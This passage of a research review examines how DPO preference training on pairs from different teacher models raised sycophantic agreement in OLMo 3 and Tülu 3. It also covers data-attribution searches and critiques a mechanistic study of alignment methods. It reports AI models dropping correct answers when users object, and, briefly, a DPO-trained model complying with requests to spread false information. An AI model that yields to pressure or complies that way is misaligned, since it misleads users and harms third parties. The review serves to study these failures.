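| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
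| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the three headings in its training answers. DPO moved it in the direction from the rejected answer to the chosen one, and kept moving it that way until nearly every word was a heading. A student trained with DPO can therefore become far more extreme than any of the chosen answers.

The effect on general ability is much smaller. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on pairs written by weaker models, DPO raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5, while SFT on the chosen answers lowered it to 56.1. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that training on pairs written by Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B raised OLMo 2 1B's average score by only 0.67 points.

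Those two Qwen3 models also wrote much of the preference data for OLMo 3. Its DPO stage used about 260,000 pairs. For 125,000 of them, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked a winner and a loser from answers by 23 open models. The last 10,000 were multi-turn conversations. Since larger models tend to write longer answers, Ettinger and colleagues dropped chat and multi-turn pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens.

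A length filter removes one unwanted difference between the teachers but leaves others, such as how each teacher behaves when a user objects.

### The pushback test

Blank and colleagues asked each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. After the model answered, the user objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research proved the answer wrong. None of the objections named a different answer. The model then had to reply with a single letter. The sycophantic agreement rate is the percentage of conversations in which the model switched from the correct answer to a wrong one, averaged over the 11 objections.

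The questions came from the 1,032, out of 14,042, that all 49 models in the study answered correctly, so differences in knowledge cannot explain differences in the rate. However, these questions are easy, and a model may behave differently when it is uncertain of the answer.

The team also tried six objections that did name a wrong option, such as "But isn't the answer B?". The table gives the percentage of answers that OLMo 3 7B changed from right to wrong.

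| Checkpoint | User names no alternative | User names a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 12.5 | 97.5 |
| After DPO | 31.6 | 96.7 |
| Final model, after RLVR | 33.0 | 94.5 |

The first column shows the paper's main result, a rise from about 12 to 32 per cent at the DPO stage. The rate rose for 10 of the 11 objections. The remaining objection never changed an answer at either stage, while the most effective one changed 92 per cent of answers after DPO, so the average depends heavily on which objections the test includes.

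The second column shows that the SFT model already gave in almost every time the user suggested a wrong answer, so DPO had little room to make this worse. DPO did make the model more likely to drop a correct answer when the user offered no alternative.

Some of these changes may be honest mistakes. Four of the 11 objections appeal to an expert, a textbook, research or the opinion of most people, and a model might take such a claim as evidence. Ren and colleagues excluded such prompts from their honesty benchmark for that reason. But the claims are unlikely to be better evidence after DPO than they were for the SFT model, so honest mistakes explain the increase in changes less well than they explain the rate itself.

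### Reversing the labels

To find out which pairs caused the rise, Blank and colleagues trained new students from the same SFT checkpoint on parts of the data. The GPT-judged pairs alone produced a rate of 21 per cent, and the delta-learning pairs alone produced 35 per cent (38.1 in the paper's appendix), which is more than the full dataset did.

They then swapped the labels on the delta-learning pairs, so that Qwen3 0.6B's answers became the chosen ones. The rate fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for the SFT model. The two runs used the same prompts, answers and loss, so the difference must come from which teacher's answers the labels favoured, rather than from the topics of the prompts or DPO training in general.

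Swapping the labels is not a practical fix. On the full MMLU test, the student trained on swapped labels scored 39.3 per cent, against 57.7 per cent for the student trained on the original ones. Part of this gap reflects a change in style, because 21 per cent of the swapped-label student's replies did not reach an answer within the 16-token limit.

### Why the ratio between the teachers should matter

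The mathematics of DPO suggests how a student should combine its two teachers. For a given prompt, let p₁(y) be the probability that the chosen teacher writes answer y, and p₀(y) the probability that the rejected teacher does. Suppose that we see two answers, a and b, and know that each teacher wrote one of them. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the chosen teacher wrote a is

p₁(a)·p₀(b) / [ p₁(a)·p₀(b) + p₀(a)·p₁(b) ] = σ( log[ p₁(a)/p₀(a) ] − log[ p₁(b)/p₀(b) ] )

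This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with log(p₁/p₀) as the reward. Delta-learning labels therefore behave like the choices of a rater who rewards each answer according to how much more typical it is of one teacher than of the other. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal DPO model gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · [ p₁(y) / p₀(y) ]^(1/β)

where π₀ is the reference model. The student should shift towards whatever the chosen teacher does more often than the rejected teacher, by an amount that depends on the ratio between them. How often the chosen teacher does it in absolute terms should not matter.

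Blank and colleagues apply this to sycophancy by replacing the two probabilities with the teachers' measured rates of sycophantic agreement, s₁ and s₀. They use ln(s₁/s₀) to predict the student's rate.

In the OLMo 3 data, Qwen3 32B gave up a correct answer 13.6 per cent of the time and Qwen3 0.6B did so 0.6 per cent of the time, a ratio of 22.5 when calculated from the unrounded rates. They kept a correct answer 86.4 and 99.4 per cent of the time, a ratio of 0.87. Training on their pairs should therefore multiply the student's odds of giving up a correct answer by (22.5/0.87)^(1/β), which is about 26 when β = 1. The SFT model's rate of 12.5 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.143. Multiplying these by 26 gives odds of 3.7, or a rate of 79 per cent. Swapping the labels divides the original odds by 26 instead, which gives a rate of 0.5 per cent.

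The measured rates were 35 and 0.6 per cent. The close match in the second case is probably luck, since OLMo 3's actual loss divides by answer length and uses a beta of 5. The formula also describes a student trained on pairs in which users object, and the OLMo 3 data has almost none. The student has to carry over a habit from other kinds of prompt, and the derivation does not show how much of the habit will transfer. The ratio is therefore better for predicting which students will be more sycophantic than for predicting their exact rates.

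### Students of different teachers

Blank and colleagues tested the prediction by having nine models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families write new answers to the delta-learning prompts. They trained 15 students, each with two teachers from one family. The log-ratio explained 76 per cent of the variance in the students' rates, and the rank correlation was 0.83. The table shows some of the pairings, with each teacher's rate in brackets.

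| Chosen teacher | Rejected teacher | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6) | +3.1 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6) | +2.2 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3 32B (13.6) | Qwen3 4B (6.7) | +0.7 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2) | +0.6 | 22.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1) | +0.5 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3) | Qwen3 4B (6.7) | −0.2 | 24.5 |
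| OLMo 2 32B (27.1) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4) | −0.5 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9) | −0.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6) | Qwen3 32B (13.6) | −3.1 | 0.6 |

The second and fourth rows support the idea that the ratio matters more than the absolute level. Llama 3.1 8B gives in more than eight times as often as Qwen3 14B, but its student was much less sycophantic because the model that supplied the rejected responses also gave in often.

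However, the fit depends heavily on one model. Qwen3 0.6B is a teacher in all six of the most extreme pairings, three with high ratios and three with low ones. For the ten other pairings in the published results, where the teachers' rates differ by less than a factor of three, the R² is only about 0.2. The log-ratio can therefore flag a pair of teachers with very different rates, but it is little help when the rates are similar.

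Sycophancy is also hard to separate from size, since the larger teacher in a pair was usually the more sycophantic. The two exceptions gave conflicting results. OLMo 2 32B gave in less than OLMo 2 7B, and the student became more sycophantic when the 7B model wrote the chosen answers, as the theory predicts. Qwen3 14B gave in slightly less than Qwen3 4B, yet the student became more sycophantic when the larger model wrote the chosen answers. Its rate almost doubled to 24.5 per cent, and fell to 6.6 per cent when the roles were swapped.

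Instruction-following, which tends to improve with model size, may therefore also contribute. Six of the 11 objections tell the model to correct itself, try again or acknowledge a mistake. A student that has learned to follow instructions more readily in general might change its answer simply because the user told it to. That would still be sycophantic agreement, but it would not have come from the teachers' sycophancy.

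Many models wrote the answers in the GPT-judged pairs. These pairs fit the same trend when the team averages the sycophancy rates of the models behind the chosen answers and, separately, of those behind the rejected ones. Some bias remains because a judge tends to prefer answers from capable models, which are often more sycophantic. But with a large pool of models, one very sycophantic model is unlikely to write all the chosen answers.

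### Other training methods

If the student learns from the contrast between two teachers, other contrastive objectives should have the same effect as DPO, and SFT should have a weaker one. Blank and colleagues trained the OLMo 3 SFT checkpoint on the same dataset with seven other methods. These include identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, and two versions of anchored preference optimisation (APO). APO-Zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, while APO-Down lowers both, the rejected one more.

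| Method | Sycophantic agreement rate (%) | Replies with no readable letter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| DPO (official checkpoint) | 31.6 | 6.1 |
| APO-Zero | 32.4 | 10.7 |
| KTO | 33.6 | 13.9 |
| SimPO | 39.2 | 7.4 |
| IPO | 42.4 | 27.2 |
| ORPO | 44.1 | 0.1 |
| APO-Down | 44.5 | 48.9 |

All six contrastive alternatives to DPO produced an effect at least as large as DPO's. The figures for IPO and APO-Down are less reliable because these two models gave many replies without a readable letter, which the rate leaves out. ORPO and SimPO use no reference model, so the effect does not depend on one.

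SFT raised the rate by 8.8 points, less than half of DPO's 19.1, even though its learning rate was five times as high. Imitating the chosen answers therefore accounts for some of the increase, but contrasting them with the rejected answers adds more. This agrees with the experiment on headings, in which the model used more headings than its training examples only when it was trained on the contrast.

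The team did not try PPO or GRPO on these prompts. Both methods train on the student's own answers, so a teacher's tendencies could reach the student only through the reward. In OLMo 3, the reinforcement-learning stage after DPO changed the rate by just 1.4 points.

### Tülu 3, where DPO lowered sycophancy

Tülu 3 8B went through the same three stages as OLMo 3, but its official DPO stage reduced sycophantic agreement. Its developers had a varied pool of models answer about 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and a lower-scoring answer the rejected one.

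Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage with two other datasets. One contained new answers to the Tülu prompts, written by Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. The other was OLMo 3's full preference dataset.

| Tülu 3 8B | User names no alternative | User names a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 11.4 | 71.4 |
| After official DPO | 7.0 | 61.2 |
| Final model, after RLVR | 5.3 | 65.7 |
| After DPO on Qwen3 answers to Tülu prompts | 27.0 | 59.7 |
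| After DPO on OLMo 3's pairs | 28.6 | 60.8 |

The first column is some of the best evidence that the data matters more than the loss. All three DPO runs used the same starting checkpoint and training method, and two of them also used the same prompts. Changing the answers changed the result from a fall of 4.4 points to a rise of 15.6 points.

In the second column, where the user named a wrong option, all three DPO models gave in less often than the SFT model, and the two trained with the Qwen3 teachers were about as resistant as the official one. Delta learning made Tülu 3 more likely to abandon an answer under a vague objection, but not more likely to adopt a specific wrong answer from the user. The paper gives this difference little weight because the ranking of models was mostly the same with both sets of objections. But the difference affects how large the problem is in practice, because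 real users who object often have an answer in mind.

Nobody can check whether the official Tülu 3 data follows the log-ratio rule, because the released pairs do not identify which model wrote each answer. As a rough substitute, Yang and colleagues scored training data along an internal direction associated with sycophancy, where zero is the average for all of a model's training data. OLMo 3's preference data scored higher than its SFT data (0.066 against 0.052), while Tülu 3's scored lower (0.001 against 0.014). Scores from different models are not directly comparable, but within each model the difference is consistent with how its sycophancy changed.

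### The search for sycophantic pairs

Blank and colleagues found little evidence that the sycophancy comes from OLMo 3 pairs that openly reward giving in. Only 4 per cent of the pairs contain more than one turn, and a keyword search followed by an AI check found 11 in which the user corrected a fact. In those 11, the user usually wanted the model to update something it had missed. Both answers complied, and the chosen one was better written.

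The team then looked for the wider bias that Shapira and colleagues describe, in which raters reward agreement with a user's false beliefs. Claude Sonnet 5 judged how far each answer endorsed the user's stated or implied position, without knowing which answer was chosen. Agreement was about equally rare in chosen and rejected answers, at 5.9 and 6.4 per cent. When only one of the two answers endorsed the user's belief, it was the chosen one 10.6 per cent of the time if the belief was false and 87.3 per cent if it was true. These labels favour correcting users' false beliefs, so DPO should have made the model less sycophantic.

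In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with their own AI judge. The judge flagged less than 1 per cent of the data as sycophantic, and more of the flagged answers were rejected than chosen.

A judge can only find what is visible in the text, so Blank and colleagues also tried probe-based data attribution, which uses a model's hidden embeddings to look for the responsible pairs. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), published by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the method.

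The method starts with prompts to which the SFT and DPO checkpoints respond differently. For each prompt, the researcher runs both responses through the SFT checkpoint, averages the hidden embeddings over each response, and subtracts the SFT response's average from the DPO response's. The mean difference over all the prompts is a vector that represents the change in behaviour. Each training pair also gets a vector, the average embedding of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The pairs whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the behaviour vector are suspected of causing the change. To test this, the researcher removes them and repeats the DPO training.

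Goodfire had used this to explain why OLMo 2 7B became more willing to help with harmful requests after DPO. For example, the SFT model refused a request to spread false information about a competitor, but the DPO model often complied if the request included a formatting instruction such as a word limit. The highest-ranked training pairs were obviously faulty, because the chosen answer complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused. Retraining without the top 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs cut harmful responses by 63 per cent. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead cut harmful responses by 78 per cent. The largest reduction, 84 per cent, came from leaving out every answer by the four worst of the 20 models that had written the data.

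The same approach failed for sycophancy. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs from the OLMo 3 data, and the retrained models were about as sycophantic as before.

Their version of the method may have been weakened by taking the embeddings of the DPO model's responses from the DPO checkpoint instead of the SFT checkpoint. As a result, their behaviour vector mixed the change in the responses with every other change DPO had made to the model's embeddings. Fel and colleagues built their vector from the SFT checkpoint alone and did a little better. Removing 30,000 pairs produced a small but statistically significant reduction. Even so, the words in the training data that activated this vector most strongly looked no more related to sycophancy than those that activated a random vector.

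A third attempt used logit-linear selection, a technique that measures how much a system prompt changes the probability a model gives to each answer. Blank and colleagues used a prompt telling the model to yield to social pressure, and ranked the delta-learning pairs by how much more the prompt raised the probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one. Under OLMo 3's training settings, a student trained on the top 25,000 pairs was no more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs. The technique did work on Tulu 2.5, an older preference dataset that did not use delta learning.

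The amount of data had a clearer effect. The table shows the rate after DPO on random samples of the delta-learning pairs.

| Pairs used | Sycophantic agreement rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (SFT model) | 12.5 |
| 10,000 | 14.3 |
| 20,000 | 17.9 |
| 50,000 | 27.3 |
| 75,000 | 31.1 |
| 100,000 | 33.0 |

Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is diffuse, with very many pairs each carrying a tiny part of it. This would explain why filtering failed, since 75,000 ordinary delta-learning pairs are enough to reproduce the whole effect. Fel and colleagues treat it as a case of subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. They had more success by changing what the model learns from each pair than by removing pairs.

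The evidence for a diffuse signal is good but not complete. Sycophancy would also rise smoothly with the number of random pairs if one kind of pair, making up a fifth of the data, caused all of the transfer. The failed searches make that less likely only to the extent that they would have detected such pairs, and none of them tested for general obedience.

### Evidence from whole training runs

Other researchers have traced sycophancy from pretraining onwards, and some of their results seem to contradict the idea that DPO is a major cause. The largest of these studies, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), covers 741 checkpoints, 504 of them saved during pretraining, from 30 model series.

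Huang and Cai used 240 short moral stories. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in a friend's cookies because the friend is deathly allergic to nuts. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint had the same verdicts to defend. The user then stated the opposite opinion, made a bare challenge such as "Are you sure?", or said something neutral. Their measure of capitulation is

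capitulation = P(verdict changes after pressure) − P(verdict changes after a neutral remark)

In OLMo 3 7B, capitulation to a stated opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, a late phase of pretraining in which the developers add instruction-style data. The later stages that produced the Instruct model, including DPO, lowered capitulation overall. In most of the 30 series, sycophancy was present before post-training, which raised it in some and lowered it in others.

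This conflicts with a simple reading of the OLMo 3 result, in which DPO creates the behaviour, but it conflicts less with the detailed results. A moral story has only two possible verdicts, so objecting to one always points to the other. The test therefore resembles the objections that name a wrong option. The OLMo 3 SFT model already gave in to those 97.5 per cent of the time, and DPO had no further effect. The subject also matters. On a second set of 240 factual claims, the Instruct model's capitulation was higher than the base model's, at 0.50 against 0.39.

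The neutral remark may explain more of the disagreement. From the DPO stage onwards, OLMo 3 Instruct reversed the verdict the researchers had supplied more often than it kept it when they simply asked again for its final answer. Huang and Cai subtract changes that occur without pressure, but the MMLU test has no neutral second turn, so every change counts as sycophantic. Part of the rise from 12 to 32 per cent could therefore be a general tendency to change answers when a conversation continues. That tendency is probably weaker on easy questions that the model has answered for itself. Repeating the MMLU test with a neutral message would show how much it contributes.

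The two studies agree that DPO can largely determine which stories a model gives in on, even when it does not raise the overall rate. Huang and Cai measured how well earlier checkpoints predict which stories the final model gives in on. After allowing for answers that change without pressure, the OLMo 3 Instruct SFT checkpoint reduced the remaining prediction error by 53 per cent and the DPO checkpoint reduced it by 92 per cent. The base model predicted very little. In Tülu 3 8B, the model's own DPO checkpoint reduced the error by 85 per cent for one kind of pressure, while a different chat model trained from the same base reduced it by at most 19 per cent.

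Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, help explain why researchers place the origin of sycophancy at different stages. They tested 13 checkpoints on four multiple-choice datasets and found two behaviours that arise at different points in training. The first is deferring to a claim that appears alongside the question. Every base model already did this, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. The second is abandoning an answer after the user objects. When the objection offered no reason and no alternative, base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained checkpoint dropped them more often than its base model did. This difference remained when the team compared questions on which the models were equally certain. The behaviour that increased during DPO in OLMo 3 is the second kind.

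In tests by Yang and colleagues, DPO made OLMo 3 only slightly more likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged. The tests used mathematical and medical questions, with objections that escalated from a simple one to one with an invented justification and citations. The SFT model already gave in more than half the time, so if DPO had made it more likely to yield to mild objections, the overall rate would have risen less.

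### Limits of the evidence

Blank and colleagues trained only student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all from the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 projects, because few developers release the checkpoints and data these experiments need. The confidence intervals around their rates reflect the number of test conversations, not repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much a student's rate would vary if they trained it again.

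They also measured sycophancy in only one setting, where the model had to answer with one letter and could not explain itself, hedge or ask the user for a reason. Many chat models would do at least one of these in an ordinary conversation, and a model that changes its letter in this format might defend its answer if it could write more.

Fel and colleagues extended their DPO experiments to OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, so the restriction to small students matters less. Their modified training reduced sycophancy at both sizes, which suggests that the problem is not limited to 7B models. However, they kept the same kind of two-turn multiple-choice test, so the transfer of sycophancy between teachers and students still needs testing in open-ended conversation.

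## How DPO changes hidden embeddings, compared with five other methods

Researchers disagree about how much DPO changes a model's hidden embeddings. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with PPO, GRPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO. In two of their three models, DPO made it harder to tell from the embeddings which of two answers was preferred. In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO adds nearly the same vector to every embedding and changes almost nothing else. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a vector added to every embedding would cancel out in Sinha and colleagues' measurement.

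### Six methods on three small models

Sinha and colleagues used three instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B and Qwen3 4B. They trained a separate copy of each model with each method, using versions of the UltraFeedback dataset. Every run used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. For a matrix of 3,072 by 3,072 numbers, a LoRA correction of rank 16 is the product of two thin matrices, so training adjusts about 98,000 numbers instead of 9.4 million. The team applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, which control how each position in the text uses information from other positions.

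The results therefore apply only to a light round of preference training after earlier post-training. A full DPO stage that updates every weight may change the embeddings more.

### Linear probes for preference

For each preference pair, the team ran both answers through the model and recorded the embedding at the last token of each, x⁺ for the chosen answer and x⁻ for the rejected one. The probe saw only the difference, Δ = x⁺ − x⁻. It had to label Δ as 1 and the reversed difference, −Δ, as 0. This amounts to fitting weights w so that

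P(answer 1 is the chosen one) = σ( w·x₁ − w·x₂ )

which is the Bradley–Terry model with w·x as the reward. The probe is thus a very simple reward model built on the embeddings.

Sinha and colleagues used 10,000 pairs, fitted a new probe at every layer of each trained model, and reported the layer with the highest accuracy on held-out data. The test therefore measures how well a new probe can read a model's embeddings, not whether a probe fitted on one model works on another. The table shows the AUROC at the best layer and the average MT-Bench score, as judged by GPT-5.4-mini.

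| Training | AUROC, SmolLM3 3B | AUROC, Llama 3.2 3B | AUROC, Qwen3 4B | MT-Bench, SmolLM3 3B | MT-Bench, Llama 3.2 3B | MT-Bench, Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.851 | 0.906 | 0.938 | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| DPO | 0.853 | 0.876 | 0.908 | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| ORPO | 0.855 | 0.860 | 0.912 | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |
| PPO | 0.852 | 0.907 | 0.938 | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
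| SimPO | 0.852 | 0.907 | 0.938 | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| GRPO | 0.904 | 0.959 | 0.967 | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| KTO | 0.971 | 0.980 | 0.988 | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |

DPO lowered the AUROC by 0.030 in both Llama and Qwen but did not change it in SmolLM3. With thousands of test pairs, the choice of pairs would typically change an AUROC by only a few thousandths, so the two falls, though modest, are probably real for these particular models. If the probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width, the preference signal became 12 to 14 per cent weaker relative to the noise. Sinha and colleagues report one training run per model and method, so it is unclear how much a second DPO run would differ.

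The MT-Bench scores show no matching loss of quality. DPO's averages are within 0.14 points of the starting models', a negligible difference on a test with 80 turns. KTO raised Llama's AUROC from 0.906 to 0.980 without improving its answers, so a probe's accuracy at reading preference from a model is a poor guide to how well the model chats. ORPO is the exception, since it both lowered Llama's AUROC and badly damaged its answers.

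GRPO's gain may not carry over to other concepts or tasks. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured, before and after training, the distance between a model's average embeddings for positive and negative examples of a concept. SFT shrank this distance for some concepts, including refusal, while GRPO-based reinforcement learning preserved it. The comparison did not include DPO.

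These probes measure preference rather than honesty. UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI judge that rated answers for several qualities. If the judge preferred a friendly answer that called Sydney the capital of Australia to a curt one that named Canberra, a correct probe would rank the false answer higher. A lower AUROC after DPO therefore doesn't mean that the model has become worse at distinguishing true from false, and a higher one after KTO doesn't mean that it has become more honest. Testing for either change requires probes trained on true and false statements.

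### Which token the probe read

Sinha and colleagues write in their main text that the probe reads the final token of each completion, but in their appendix they write that it reads the final token of the prompt.

The second description cannot be literally correct. A language model computes each embedding from the text up to that position, and both answers in a pair follow the same prompt. At the end of the prompt, x⁺ and x⁻ would therefore be identical, Δ would be zero, and every AUROC would be 0.5. The lowest AUROC is 0.851, so the embeddings must contain information from the answers. In the appendix, "prompt" probably means the whole input, including the answer.

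DPO adjusts the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and the model predicts each of those tokens from the embedding one position earlier. The embedding at the last token predicts only what comes after the answer, so the DPO loss never trains it directly. It changes only because it shares weights with the earlier positions. There was therefore little reason to expect DPO to make preference easier to read from the last embedding, even if it taught the model to write preferred answers.

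Overlap between the training and test data could also have inflated every score. Each pair appears in the data twice, as Δ and −Δ, and Sinha and colleagues do not report whether they kept both copies on the same side of the split. If they did not, the training data could have included many of the test pairs in reverse.

### Sparse autoencoders

A linear probe looks for one distinction at a time, but an embedding carries many at once. Models appear to represent more concepts than an embedding has numbers, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rebuilding each embedding h from a large dictionary of fixed directions:

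h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each direction dₖ is called a feature, and its activation fₖ measures how strongly it is present. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but allows only a few activations above zero, about 64 per token in this study. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as legal language or a question about cooking.

For each starting model, the team picked as an "anchor" the feature with the highest average activation over tokens that carry content. They then passed the trained models' embeddings through the starting model's autoencoder and measured the same feature. After DPO, the anchor still had the highest average activation in all three models. ORPO weakened it sharply in Llama and Qwen. One feature per model is far too few to describe a whole embedding, and because the team chose the anchor partly for its strength, it may be unusually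 hard to displace.

The published settings are also inconsistent. Sinha and colleagues give the dictionary size as 4,096, but the anchors are features 15,132, 6,910 and 10,154, all too high for a dictionary of that size. The real dictionaries may have been eight times as wide as the embeddings, like those of the crosscoders described below, which would be large enough to include all three.

The stated length of training is a more serious problem. Training on 200,000 tokens in batches of 2,048 gives about 98 updates, but the learning rate was supposed to reach its full value only after 100. Either one of these numbers is wrong or the autoencoders had barely begun to learn. The reported 400 per cent fall in ORPO's median activation in Qwen is also impossible, because an activation that is never negative can fall by at most 100 per cent. These problems don't affect the probe scores, which do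 not use the autoencoders.

The team also concludes that preference training consistently made embeddings harder for an autoencoder to rebuild, but its own figures are mixed. After DPO, the share of variation that the autoencoder captured fell from 93.3 to 91.7 per cent in Llama but rose from 94.1 to 96.9 per cent in Qwen. The team measured the trained and starting models at different layers, which could explain either change.

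### Crosscoders

Two autoencoders trained on two models will learn different dictionaries, which makes their features hard to match. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of activations for both models. In the form that *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses to compare a tuned model with its base, the activations for a token are

f = ReLU( E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + b )

where h₁ and h₂ are the two models' embeddings of that token, E₁ and E₂ are learned matrices, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The crosscoder then rebuilds each model's embedding from the same activations but with separate directions. Feature k therefore has one direction in the starting model, dₖ, and another in the trained model, dₖ′.

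Sinha and colleagues used a variant that keeps the 400 strongest activations, and compared each feature's two directions with two numbers:

ρ = ‖d′‖ / ( ‖d‖ + ‖d′‖ ), and θ = the angle between d and d′

Suppose a feature's direction has length 2 in the starting model. If training leaves its length and direction unchanged, ρ is 0.5, θ is zero, and the feature is preserved. If the length drops to 1, ρ falls to 0.33 and the feature is attenuated. If the length stays at 2 but the direction turns by 60 degrees, ρ remains 0.5 and the feature is rotated.

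All six methods kept most features shared between the two models. Sinha and colleagues report that DPO rotated more of the shared features, while ORPO attenuated many of them. They conclude that DPO's rotation moved preference information out of the directions that had held it, and that this lowered the AUROC.

Their appendix gives several reasons to treat these categories with caution. About 95 per cent of the crosscoders' features were dead by the end of training, meaning they never activated. In Llama, that would leave roughly 1,100 working features out of about 24,600. Two of the 18 crosscoders, those for KTO and ORPO in Llama, also captured less of the starting model's variation than the team's own minimum.

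In 17 of the 18 runs, a feature counted as unique to the trained model if ρ exceeded 0.5. But ρ = 0.5 means that the feature is equally strong in both models, so a feature that became 4 per cent stronger would count as new. For ORPO in Llama, the cut-off was 0.78. If these thresholds are reported correctly, the same change can fall into different categories for different methods, which makes the comparison between DPO's and ORPO's features unreliable.

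### Testing the claimed cause

If DPO applied the same rotation R to every embedding, a new probe could score each pair as before. The pair's difference Δ would become RΔ, and a probe with weights Rw would give it the score (Rw)·(RΔ) = w·Δ. Readability falls only if features rotate by different amounts and begin to overlap. For example, if the preference feature starts at right angles to a topic feature and turns 30 degrees towards it, only 87 per cent of its length remains at right angles to the topic feature. That would be about enough to explain the fall in Llama, but Sinha and colleagues did not test whether the preference features had moved towards others.

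They link the damage to losses that directly train on the difference in log-probability between two answers, as DPO and ORPO do, and they group SimPO with PPO as a method that improves the model iteratively. But SimPO also compares the log-probabilities of fixed pairs of answers, so it belongs with DPO and ORPO. If that kind of loss caused the damage, SimPO should have lowered the AUROC too.

The table compares the main training settings and repeats the result for Llama.

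| Method | Training examples | Learning rate (× 10⁻⁷) | Change in Llama's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | 5 | −0.030 |
| SimPO | The same pairs | 5 | +0.001 |
| KTO | Single labelled answers | 5 | +0.074 |
| GRPO | The model's own answers | 10 | +0.053 |
| PPO | The model's own answers | 30 | +0.001 |
| ORPO | Pairs | 50 | −0.046 |

DPO and SimPO are the most closely matched methods. Both used the same preference pairs, learning rate and batch size, and made one pass through the data. However, the maximum text length was 512 tokens for DPO and 1,024 for SimPO, and Sinha and colleagues don't give a beta for DPO. DPO's reference model and SimPO's averaging over tokens could also affect the comparison.

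SimPO may simply have changed the model less. *Value Drifts* (2025) traced the political stances of chat models through training and found that DPO amplified the chosen stance when the SFT model already favoured it, while SimPO caused smaller shifts. The suggested reason is that SimPO's updates tend to fade once the two answers are separated by its target margin. PPO also largely kept the SFT model's stances. In the study by Sinha and colleagues, SimPO and PPO changed all three AUROCs by no more than 0.001. The models may have learned something while keeping their geometry, or they may have learned very little. A fair comparison would train models with each method until they preferred the chosen answers equally strongly, then compare their embeddings.

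Sinha and colleagues credit KTO's high scores to loss aversion, which means penalising bad answers more than rewarding good ones. Their own settings contradict this, because they gave both kinds of answer a weight of 1.0. The data could also explain the scores. They drew the probe's pairs from "the corresponding UltraFeedback data split", and KTO had its own version of the dataset. If KTO's probes used different pairs from the other probes, its scores are not directly comparable with theirs. This is less of a concern for DPO and SimPO, which shared a version.

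ORPO's learning rate was ten times DPO's, and the resulting Llama model scored 2.12 on MT-Bench. That model's features could have weakened because training damaged the model, rather than because ORPO typically weakens features.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they did not intervene on any component to test for a cause. For instance, they could have rotated the affected features back in the DPO model and checked whether the AUROC recovered. Without such a test, we can't tell whether the rotation caused the fall in AUROC or only accompanied it.

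### DPO as a steering vector

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's embeddings to change its behaviour, for example to make it more polite. Raina and colleagues argue that DPO effectively learns one. Their argument starts from the same identity for single-token answers that Razin and colleagues used to explain likelihood displacement. A token's log-probability is the dot product of its unembedding with the final embedding h, minus the logarithm of a sum over the whole vocabulary. The sum is the same for both answers, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other:

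log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) = (W⁺ − W⁻)·h

A DPO step on such a pair therefore moves h along W⁺ − W⁻. Raina and colleagues call this difference the preference vector and describe it as nearly the same for every prompt.

The identity does not show that different examples share one preference direction. A pair with "Canberra" over "Sydney" has a different preference vector from a pair with "No" over "Never". *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) also objects that the direction is fixed for a fixed pair of tokens, but that a direction shared across examples requires a further approximation.

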